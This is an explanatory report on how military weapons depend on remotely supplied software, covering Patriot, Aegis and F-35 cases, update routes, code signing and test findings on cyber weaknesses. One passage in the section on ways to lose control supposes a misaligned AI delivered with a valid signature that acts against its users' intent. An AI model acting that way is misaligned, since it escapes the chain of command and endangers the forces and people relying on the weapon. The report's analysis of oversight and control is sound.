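# Remote software dependence in military systems and the loss of human control

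## How software reaches a weapon and how control can be lost

Fighter jets, warships, missiles, satellite terminals and command centres all run on software, which the armed forces that use them seldom write themselves. The manufacturer or technology company that writes it often continues to correct it, supply it with data or run part of it on its own computers for as long as the system is in service. This creates remote software dependence, in which people outside the force, sometimes in another country, can change how a weapon behaves, or whether it works at all, without going near it. Such dependence can affect human authority over weapons, which is the ability of the lawful chain of command to direct, stop and override a system in practice as well as formally.

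The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) lists functions that depend on software, including switching a system on and off, targeting a missile, maintaining a pilot's oxygen and flying the aircraft. The US Navy has tried for decades to sail with smaller crews, partly because it assumed machines could take over manual tasks. A ship designed that way has fewer people aboard to do those tasks by hand if the machines fail.

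Armed forces accept dependence on software because it makes their weapons more effective. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) compares an anti-aircraft missile's analogue radar with its digital upgrade. The analogue radar needs highly trained operators and can take only a few instructions from headquarters. The digital one has clear displays, accepts targets from distant sensors and counters jamming automatically. For the SA-3, a Soviet-era missile, the upgrade raises the advertised chance of a kill from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But it also gives attackers a network, software and outsourced hardware to target, and crews who have only used the automated version may lose the ability to notice manipulation and override it. Schneider distinguishes "digitally-enabled" forces, which can fall back on a radar's own targeting when outside data stop, from "digitally-dependent" ones,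 which have kept no such fallback. In 2016 she thought few if any states were fully dependent, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way.

### One update, step by step

Suppose engineers find a fault in the software of a ship's air-defence radar and want to correct it. The update route is the path the correction takes from the developer to the radar, and different people handle the software at different points along it.

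The manufacturer's programmers write the correction, but they don't write all the software it works with. Many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software, including any weaknesses it contains. A programmer at the manufacturer, or someone outside the company who maintains one of those components, can introduce a fault by accident or on purpose.

A build system then turns the source code into a program that the radar can run. Reviewers mostly read source code, so an intruder who controls the build system can add code that no reviewer sees. Some weapon programmes now do this work in a "software factory", a shared set of tools with which developers, users and managers work together daily. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), recommends cyber assessments of software factories and their supply chains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report*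 (2026).

Next the developer signs the program. Code signing lets a device check who issued an update and that nobody has altered it since. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the finished file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The radar uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that the file it received has the same fingerprint. A valid signature does not show that the program is safe, because a hidden function added before signing is signed with the rest of the file. Anyone who steals the secret key can make the radar accept any program, and a navy that lacks the key cannot install its own repairs, even if its engineers can write them.

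The signed file then goes out over a network, by satellite or on a disc. Whoever distributes it can delay it or send it only to some customers. GAO found in 2018 that some deployed US weapons could take new software only when they returned to specific locations. The Army wants faster delivery, and in its fiscal 2026 budget text, in a copy held by the contracting database HigherGov, it promises more electronic and automated delivery of updates to deployed weapons. Other systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Someone has to carry the update to them on a USB device or compact disc, which can also bring in an attack.

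The navy should test the file before loading it. GAO remarked that a bad patch, which is an inconvenience in an email system, could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Changing one component can also disrupt others that depend on it. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Waiting is also risky, because the makers of commercial components usually announce their patches publicly, and attackers can learn from the announcements where unpatched systems are weak.

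Then a technician loads the file. The radar's firmware, the built-in software that starts the device and runs its basic functions, checks the signature and lets the new program start. Loading is the user's last chance to refuse a change, and a force that allows automatic installation gives it up.

Once the program is running, the crew directs it, but the radar also receives signals, messages from other ships and perhaps data from its maker. DOT&E treats any exchange of information as a potential access point for an adversary, and GAO pointed out that radio and radar receivers are among the less obvious access points.

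### What a weapon may depend on

Firmware is the most self-contained form of software dependence because it sits inside the device and keeps working even if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks off relations. Replacing it is dangerous because damaged firmware can leave the device unable to start. The device then cannot receive a repair over the network, so somebody has to open it up or replace the whole device.

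Losing periodic updates and mission data degrades a weapon more gradually. Mission data are files loaded into the weapon, separate from its main program, that describe threats, targets and terrain. An aircraft that stops receiving them can still fly and shoot, but its information about enemy radars becomes more outdated each time the enemy changes them. Its owners have some time to find another source or learn to write the files themselves. How much time they have depends on how quickly the enemy makes changes.

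A live connection allows no such interval. The system must reach a server run by the supplier for data, permission, connection or computation, and the function stops when the server stops responding. How much else stops depends on whether the designers provided a degraded mode, a planned way of operating with some links, data or software missing. The crew of an aircraft in flight is much less able than an office to shut down and restart its computers. The Pentagon revised its requirements in 2015 so that systems would have to operate in a degraded cyber environment. However, the change applied mainly to new programmes, and GAO warned that many years could pass before weapons designed under it reached the field.

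Vendor servers are also hard for a customer to inspect. In at least one case, a service test agency could not fully assess a US weapon system because the system ran over the contractor's corporate networks, which the testers had no permission to attack.

A force can use a supplier's AI model in two ways. If the supplier hosts the model, every request travels to the supplier's computers and back, so the force is exposed to all the risks of a live connection. The supplier can also replace the model with one that responds differently to the same request. Alternatively, the supplier can provide a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, for the force to run on its own machines. Nobody outside can then switch the model off, provided it needs no outside permission to run. The force can also keep a known version in use until it chooses to change, a practice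 called version pinning. It still relies on the supplier for the next version and for knowledge of how the supplier trained the current one. It needs that knowledge because examining the weights does not yet reliably show what a model will do in untested situations.

One weapon can have all of these dependencies at once, and they can fail separately.

### Four ways to lose control

A supplier can withhold something a weapon needs, such as a data file, a signature or access to a server. It may do so on its government's orders or in a contract dispute, or its servers may break down. If the system contains a kill switch, a built-in means of disabling it remotely, whoever controls the switch can use it. The weapon then works badly or not at all, which can be fatal in battle. But a disabled missile battery does not fire on its own side, and its crew will usually know that it is not working.

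Someone can alter the software, either before the developer signs it or afterwards, by re-signing it with a stolen key. The altered weapon might report a false position, ignore one class of target or select friendly forces as targets. An update normally goes to every unit of a type, so a single alteration can also cause a common-mode failure, in which a fault in a shared part disables or misdirects many units at once.

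An intruder can take over the command link without making any lasting change to the software, either by sending orders that the weapon accepts as its operator's or by changing what the operator sees. In one test that GAO reviewed, the test team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. As a civilian comparison, GAO cited a 2015 experiment in which researchers hacked into a Jeep Cherokee through an Internet-connected component, then shut off its engine and controlled its brakes.

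Lastly, the software itself may act against its users' intent, with no intruder anywhere. Ordinary programming errors have always been able to cause this. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would be a newer cause, and it could arrive from the authorised supplier with a valid signature. (A compromised AI, one that an outsider or insider has altered or taken over, belongs with alteration and takeover.)

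Withholding software deprives a force of its weapon. Alteration, takeover and misbehaving software can leave the weapon, including its sensors and warhead, in working order but outside the chain of command's control. Commanders can plan around a missing weapon, but they must first recognise that they have lost control of a working one, and tests suggest this is difficult. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without detection. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for it. In a third test, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

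A supplier that can withhold signed updates from a weapon can usually also issue one that turns the weapon against its owner. Anyone else who obtained the signing key might be able to do the same. A military that trusts its supplier not to cut it off is therefore also relying on the supplier's security staff to protect that key.

### What testers have found

The fullest public account of these weaknesses is still the 2018 review, which drew on tests of US weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that an adversary could use to defeat the mission. A two-person team gained access to one weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a Pentagon test official reasonably objected that such timings mean little when a determined adversary can spend months or years.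 Some teams looked up default passwords online. One team found that only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment had been corrected, and took control by exploiting the same weaknesses again.

Several programme officials thought the tests unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra help stood in for the time and money that a capable enemy could spend. That reply is persuasive, because most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, one team had just 41 hours, and the teams generally used basic to moderate techniques. However, the weapons were still in development, so their makers could fix the flaws before delivery, and GAO cautioned that its examples did not apply to every system. The examples are also old, so they show how poorly a generation of weapons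 was protected during development, but not how many of the flaws remain.

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems were survivable, which includes withstanding cyber attack. It found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, with the shortfalls mostly due to cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 30 percent of systems survivable (40 of 132), but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend. The office also lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 evaluation reports that year, and some networks and subsystems were still off-limits to cyber testers.

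One case in the same report shows how software can enter service before it has been fully tested. The Space Force had planned a simulated attack on its new space command-and-control software in fiscal 2025. DOT&E found shortcomings in the draft test plan, and the programme never submitted a revised one. Instead, it ran an assessment under the unapproved plan, and in September 2025 the Space Force accepted ATLAS, the part of the software that tracks objects in space, for operational use. DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether it would survive an attack, and the programme did not plan to run the full test in fiscal 2026.

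The Pentagon requires cyber testing during development for all its systems, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, but programmes often do it late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed key cyber assessments before the events those assessments should inform. Among programmes on the "middle tier", a fast track meant to take no more than five years, 4 of 19 had completed the assessments on time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Several others planned tests for later, when flaws are harder to fix. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every access attempt, even from inside its own network. Some said their system had no network connection, but this is a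 weak reason because attacks can also come through USB devices and radio receivers.

Meanwhile, DOT&E, the office that checks the testing, has shrunk since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to it in late May 2025. In the order, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he called some of the office's functions "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory" and said they slowed the fielding of weapons. The office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to totals calculated from figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber assessment team fell from 10 to 5, then rose to 9. The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight dropped from 265 to 173 in a year.

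The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that the loss of expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had offered no analysis to justify the reorganisation. Scanlon (2026) noted in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO had not confirmed any case of a weapon reaching troops with such a shortfall, and that some programmes left the oversight list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. Undocumented shortfalls are hard for auditors to find, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. As of February 2026, the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts.

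## Why armed forces want fast updates: Patriot missiles, warships and patching

A force could avoid many of these dangers by refusing all outside changes once a weapon has entered service, but the weapon would keep every fault it had on delivery while the enemy fielded new missiles and attackers learned more about the weapon's old code. In February 1991 an American air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed because of a software fault that the Army had already corrected, but the corrected software was still on its way to the battery.

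### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and eight missile launchers. Its designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and expected it to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf War the Army kept Patriots in fixed positions, sometimes running for days, to defend against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how this new use exposed a weakness in the way the battery's computer handled time.

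After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only that area, known as the range gate. If it finds an object there, it treats the object as a Scud. The prediction depends on the target's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time makes the predicted position wrong.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers from the moment the system started. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and its binary digits (0.000110011001100...) repeat for ever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it chopped off the rest, as *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university teaching page, explains. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counted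 3.6 million tenths of a second, which gives a total error of

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in that time. But GAO's table lists a range gate shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
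|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the gate and the system could no longer track it.

An incomplete software update helped to cause the failure. The update added a more accurate way of converting the time, which the program needed in about half a dozen places. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explained that the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, leaving an error that would largely have cancelled if both times had contained it.

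The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama had two weeks' notice of the problem. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. The system loses a Scud at a shift of 50 percent, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so Army officials could have calculated the limit of about 20 hours. They didn't, because they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming, but it didn't specify how many hours counted as very long.

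On 25 February, one of the six batteries protecting Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery did not engage the missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

The Army had spent five days on the correction and ten on delivering it, mostly because it had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Over an electronic link, the software could have reached Dhahran with more than a week to spare. But the crew could have managed without it. Switching the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to do this every few hours would have kept the gate on target. The Project Office could already send messages to users and needed only to send a more precise one. Even a correctly aimed radar might not have saved the barracks. Skeel noted serious doubts about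 whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

Isolation had also kept the developers from learning how their weapon performed. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders left portable recorders unused because they feared that one might unexpectedly shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs, and the recordings revealed the fault. The American commanders' caution was understandable, since the Army modified the software six times during the conflict and each installation already shut a battery down for at least one to two hours.

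Software without such a fault can still become outdated when an enemy changes its weapons. A Ukrainian defence attaché told Roaten, in *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*, that Ukraine's Patriots have intercepted fewer Russian missiles since Russia altered the missiles' trajectories. RTX and Lockheed, the American manufacturers, are working with Ukraine on a response. *Iskander*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts 345 attacks that included Iskander or Kinzhal ballistic missiles. In 273 of them, Ukraine intercepted none of those missiles. Some of these 273 attacks were probably aimed at places that Ukraine's six Patriot batteries did not cover, so the count overstates how often Patriot failed.

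### Updating warships during the Red Sea fighting

The US Navy had a faster way to learn from combat by the time Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in October 2023. Its destroyers use Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's SPY radar to its weapons. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics for the fleet, led the effort to adapt Aegis and its crews to Houthi drones and missiles. The center's commander, Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, described the process in Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024).

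After an engagement, the crew sent home their account of events and recordings from the ship's radars, sensors and combat system. The destroyer USS Mason alone sent about five terabytes during its deployment, according to USNI News' *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* (2024). Analysts from the centre, several Navy laboratories, Johns Hopkins University and Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software with the Navy, then looked for ways the ship could do better.

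Some of their advice needed no new software. The Red Sea's atmosphere is unusually difficult for radar, so the analysts recommended SPY radar settings to suit it. They also suggested that crews look for the speeds typical of Houthi weapons instead of those of Chinese or Russian missiles. Fabey's *Radar and tactics modifications help USN forces counter Houthi unmanned threats* reported that scientists in the United States also refined the settings of other equipment, including aircraft radars. In Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025), a senior commander said that in the six to nine hours before USS Stockdale came under attack in November 2024, its crew used analysis from San Diego at least three times to adjust the ship's radar and tactics.

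Other fixes required changes to Aegis itself. The Navy used to hold small changes back for the next major version, but a process called Aegis Speed to Capability now lets it send them separately. Marks said, without giving figures, that the changes helped counter drones and brought "a significant increase in capability", but he would not describe them further. He also thought the Navy's existing tactics were sound and needed changes only "in the margins", which suggests that the updates were useful but did not decide the outcome.

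Officers agree that analysis has become much faster, though their figures differ. In TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, recalled posting Aegis tapes home as a young officer and waiting months for the results. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who headed the surface fleet, said the first Red Sea engagement took about 40 days to analyse and later ones took 48 hours plus some final checks. Another officer told USNI News that the time had fallen from 55 days to 72 hours. By January 2025 the Navy had used this faster analysis process 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025).

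Writing and testing new software takes longer than analysing a recording. An officer in charge of the Aegis missile-defence programme said in Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024) that fixes reached the fleet in two weeks to three months. Lockheed Martin (2025) claimed in a sponsored article that one update went from a request to a certified product in "a matter of days", and that crews in the Red Sea then installed it over the air. In 1991, the Patriot correction reached Dhahran 15 days after the Israeli data arrived, so the Navy's quickest fixes were not always much faster overall. However, delivery took two thirds of the time in 1991, and a satellite link can nearly eliminate that step. Most of the remaining delay is writing and testing, which a force may not want to skip.

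The Navy did keep some checks. The Abraham Lincoln Carrier Strike Group tested changes to Aegis before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Specialists sometimes flew out to a ship to make sure its crew loaded the software correctly. Lockheed Martin said that sailors facing a missile "cannot afford to be in a beta test". Because crews installed the updates themselves, they also had a chance to refuse or postpone them.

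Faster updates have since become routine policy. During the 2026 war with Iran, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, whose office buys the Navy's combat systems, credited automated testing and virtualised systems (software copies of a ship's computers) with helping his staff decide sooner whether an update was ready (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). Lockheed Martin has begun a six-month cycle of updates and certifications for the Navy's newest combat software, according to *Lockheed Martin delivers first Integrated Combat System-enabled baseline to U.S. Navy* (Chomsky).

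If a ship can receive a correction within days, anyone who gains control of the update route can also reach it more easily. Its crew may also come to rely on the analysts ashore. Sam Tangredi of the US Naval War College told Defense One that a good captain expects high-technology systems to fail when they are needed, and plans how to manoeuvre if a missile doesn't launch.

### Patching when AI finds the flaws

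The Patriot and Aegis updates made weapons work better against an enemy's missiles. Security patches protect the software itself from attack, and during 2026 AI greatly increased the number organisations had to install. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI also helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and in Java, which many large companies use.

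AI helps attackers too. In November, Google reported that hackers were using it to take security patches apart and work out which flaws they corrected (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said in the same article that AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. If he is right, defenders will often learn of a flaw before they have a repair they trust.

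An isolated system therefore becomes weaker over time even if its code never changes, because more of its flaws become known. Isolation still makes an attack harder, which gives the owner more time to test each patch. But if the owner never installs any, an attacker who reaches the system can choose among years of published flaws. Old equipment makes the problem worse. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, warned that organisations would struggle to upgrade ageing systems whose designers never planned for modern threats.

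Rushed patching can also disrupt systems, and this seems to have happened even at the security-conscious National Security Agency (NSA). On 17 November 2026 NSANet, a classified internal network used by the agency's employees, went offline. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert in October had caused some systems, including at the NSA, to "not come back up" as expected. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

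The NSA described only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important functions kept working because its infrastructure has several layers of backup. Its statement mentioned neither PHP nor AI. In private, the agency and Wall Street executives reportedly told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages. Stanciuc took this from a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed sources and had not confirmed it independently. Clayton had an interest in calming fears of a foreign attack, but Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, reached a similar view. He blamed pressure to patch many systems "often all at once" in a statement to Tucker and Toropin (2026), *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, but added that investigators still had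 to find out exactly what had happened. Patching is the best-supported explanation so far, with AI contributing indirectly by helping to find the flaws that made the patches urgent.

If Clayton's account is correct, a classified network closed to outsiders still needed urgent repairs because it used the same software as public websites. The agency's own maintenance was enough to take the network down, without an attack.

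In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if staff are not careful. A military can reduce this risk by updating a few units first, as the Navy did with the Lincoln group, so that a bad patch cannot disable the whole fleet. The remaining ships stay exposed to the original flaw while they wait, and AI has made that wait more dangerous. A trial period can also be too short to reveal a fault. Microsoft traced part of its worldwide outage on 11 November to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing the previous summer.

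## The F-35: mission data and logistics servers held by one country

The US government controlled how its Navy's destroyers in the Red Sea received new software, but most air forces that fly the F-35 stealth fighter do not control how their jets are updated. The programme had 19 foreign partners and customers in March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'*. The American company Lockheed Martin builds the jet, and the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office manages support for all operators. A foreign air force owns its aircraft and decides when to fly them, but it depends on the United States for much of what makes them useful in a war.

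### What the jet needs from outside

An F-35 squadron needs logistics software, new versions of the software aboard the jet, spare parts and mission data.

The logistics software is the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which the Pentagon is gradually replacing with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). According to Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35* (2016), squadrons with older aircraft use several separate programs to plan missions, order parts and track repairs, while ALIS combines these jobs. Each squadron's own servers exchange data with a national server, and the national servers exchange data with one global server at Lockheed Martin in Fort Worth, Texas. According to DOT&E (2024), the squadron's servers process data from the aircraft to find faults and track how much life remains in critical parts. They also use records of damage and repairs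 to work out how visible each jet is to radar.

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that inaccurate or missing data in ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, had sometimes grounded jets that were ready to fly.

New software for the aircraft itself arrives slowly, even for American squadrons. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* describes one version, 30R08, which the programme planned to release in March 2023 after three iterations. By the end of fiscal 2025 the developers had produced at least 13, and squadrons still did not have it. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it that year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The programme had also delivered 158 jets with a newer set of computers, but none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat. A country cut off from aircraft software for fiscal 2025 would have missed no new combat capability,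 because the programme fielded none that year. But it would have lost the supplier's help with the jet's many faults, which sometimes force pilots to restart its mission systems in flight.

Spare parts are a more immediate problem. Countries in the programme draw on a shared global pool, and GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) notes a 2012 decision that the US government would hold title to any part not installed in an aircraft. A spare in a warehouse abroad can therefore be American property until a mechanic fits it. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that many of the jet's electronic boxes are sealed and that foreign operators have to send them to designated facilities for repair.

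The United States itself has trouble keeping F-35s flying. Its jets could carry out at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 but only 44 percent in fiscal 2025. GAO blamed part shortages and slow repairs, among other causes. Air Force officials added that some new jets had arrived unfit for missions because of late software. The Pentagon also lacks some of the technical data it needs to do repairs without contractors. Its mechanics cannot fix serious corrosion on their own, for example. Lockheed Martin therefore has some leverage over the US government as well as over foreign buyers.

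### How a mission data file is made

The F-35 is designed to find and identify enemies while emitting as few signals of its own as possible. To do this, its software combines readings from several sensors and compares them with the threats and targets listed in the mission data file. The file also contains models of enemy radars, which the system uses to plot a "blue line", the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect the jet. The defence writer Bill Sweetman called the file the jet's "electronic battle manual" in a post quoted in The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). An American squadron commander quoted in Tortorano's *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs* (2015) said that without mission data the F-35 was "a very pretty, and some would say very loud, aircraft".

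Engineers compile what their governments know about enemy radars and missiles, including signals that F-35s have recorded on earlier flights, into a file for the region where the jets will operate. They run the file in a laboratory on real aircraft hardware to check that the jet would recognise each threat correctly. The squadron loads the finished file through ALIS or ODIN before a mission. Afterwards, pilots review their recordings and report how well the file performed, and the engineers use their comments in the next version, as DVIDS's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes.

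Most of this work happens at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The 513th Electronic Warfare Squadron, which has Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps staff, leads the laboratory for American jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Foreign customers use a separate unit, the Partner Support Complex, whose staff numbers are listed in the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*.

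| Laboratory for | Foreign staff | US staff |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway and Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| All other foreign users | none listed | 40 |

The foreign customers pay the whole cost of the complex. Even so, US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and American security rules reserve certain tasks for US citizens. Italy completed its first file "on its own" in 2022, but at Eglin and under these rules. Britain, Australia and Canada have gone further and turned their laboratory into a squadron, as Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024) announced, but it is still on an American base.

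A new mission data file takes time even when everyone cooperates. *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (Smith, 2024) reports that a US Marine squadron aboard the carrier Abraham Lincoln needed one quickly in 2024. Engineers and testers finished it in six weeks instead of the usual three months (NAVAIR, 2024). Sweetman expects updates to be "rapid and frequent" during a war. A country that had never built a complete file without American help would probably struggle to produce one even in three months.

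As the mission data file ages, the jet may fail to identify a radar whose signal has changed, and the route it shows the pilot may pass within range of a missile battery that moved after analysts finished the file. The pilot may not notice either error. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without updates could fly but "would be much more likely to be shot down".

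Making the files in one place also risks common-mode failure, because a mistake or an intruder in a laboratory could put false data in every jet that uses its files. Testers began simulated attacks on the American laboratory in fiscal 2024 and planned to continue them the next year, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. In fiscal 2025, however, they carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests across the F-35 programme, mainly because the test team had lost many staff.

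### How long a disconnected F-35 can fly

F-35s are usually said to be able to operate for 30 days if cut off, a figure that dates from April 2016 and concerns the loss of data links. Dave Scott of Lockheed Martin told Defense News that a squadron could work independently and store its data for about 30 days without connecting to its national server. The Pentagon told GAO that the whole fleet could operate for a similar period if maintainers tracked their work offline. GAO had reported users' fears that ALIS had no backup and that the failure of one central server "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline". Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, the head of the programme office, said there was "absolutely" no truth in the claim that losing the connection could ground the fleet.

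General Ellen Pawlikowski, who was in charge of Air Force logistics and procurement, compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. She said her crews could fuel a jet, fly it and replace a part if they had the spare, but would eventually have to record the replacement in ALIS so that the supply chain could send another. The 30-day figure therefore depends on the connection returning and parts continuing to arrive, and is little guide to what would happen if a government decided to cut a country off.

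The Pentagon has since tested shorter interruptions. In August 2023 a unit operated four F-35As for six flying days with its main squadron server offline, using only the rugged laptops that mechanics plug into the aircraft. It then needed three more flying days to resynchronize the records. The unit had advance notice and time to prepare, and the maintainers found Lockheed Martin's instructions useful but incomplete. A year later testers cut the link between the squadron and national servers instead. Neither test examined what would happen once parts ran out.

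TWZ expects that if a country lost all American support, its fleet would become unusable fairly quickly, though it does not estimate how long that would take. The country could use up its spare parts and then strip some jets to keep others flying. American F-35s are often out of action even when the supply chain is working, so a shortage of parts would probably ground most of the country's fleet before the loss of a server did.

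The move to ODIN should make short interruptions easier to manage, but it has taken years longer than planned. By January 2022 the F-35 Joint Program Office had installed the first 14 sets of ODIN hardware. Two years later the hardware was reaching more of the fleet but still ran ALIS software. Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported that the new software had slipped by about two years. The programme office had planned to transfer the old software in one step but decided instead to convert it gradually, with releases six months apart. It scheduled the second release, which was meant to work better when disconnected, for early 2026 and the third for that summer.

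The changeover from ALIS to ODIN was still under way in 2026, and DOT&E's latest account treats ALIS as the working system. *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes a $47.6 million order for hardware and support, including more of the transition, due for completion by December. ODIN keeps the same three levels of servers. It will belong to the US government, which gives the Pentagon more control over its contractor but doesn't help foreign air forces gain any.

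### The kill-switch dispute

In early March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain began to ask whether Washington could do something similar to its allies' F-35s, perhaps with a hidden kill switch. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, replied that he had "no indication that this is possible" and that the jet was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use it in self-defence. Lockheed Martin pointed journalists to both statements. Later that month the programme office also said that "there is no kill switch".

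No evidence has contradicted these denials. But foreign operators are not allowed to test the jet independently outside the United States, so they have to take the assurances partly on trust. Even if tests found no problem in today's software, they would not cover the next release. The Aviationist reasonably argues that cutting off access to ALIS or ODIN would not stop an aircraft in the air, because neither is connected to the jet's operational controls. But the network carries mission data to the jet, and TWZ warned before the dispute that an attacker might use it to spread false information. If the US government did this to an ally, it would break its contracts and could endanger the rest of the fleet.

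Several analysts replied that Washington would not need a kill switch. Pettyjohn said that a country without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks would have its jets "quickly hobbled", and TWZ reached the same conclusion. In 2019 the United States, with other partners' support, expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, then withheld jets and parts that Turkey had already paid for. The case shows that Washington will exclude an ally, but not how fast a working fleet would decline, because Turkey never brought its F-35s into service at home.

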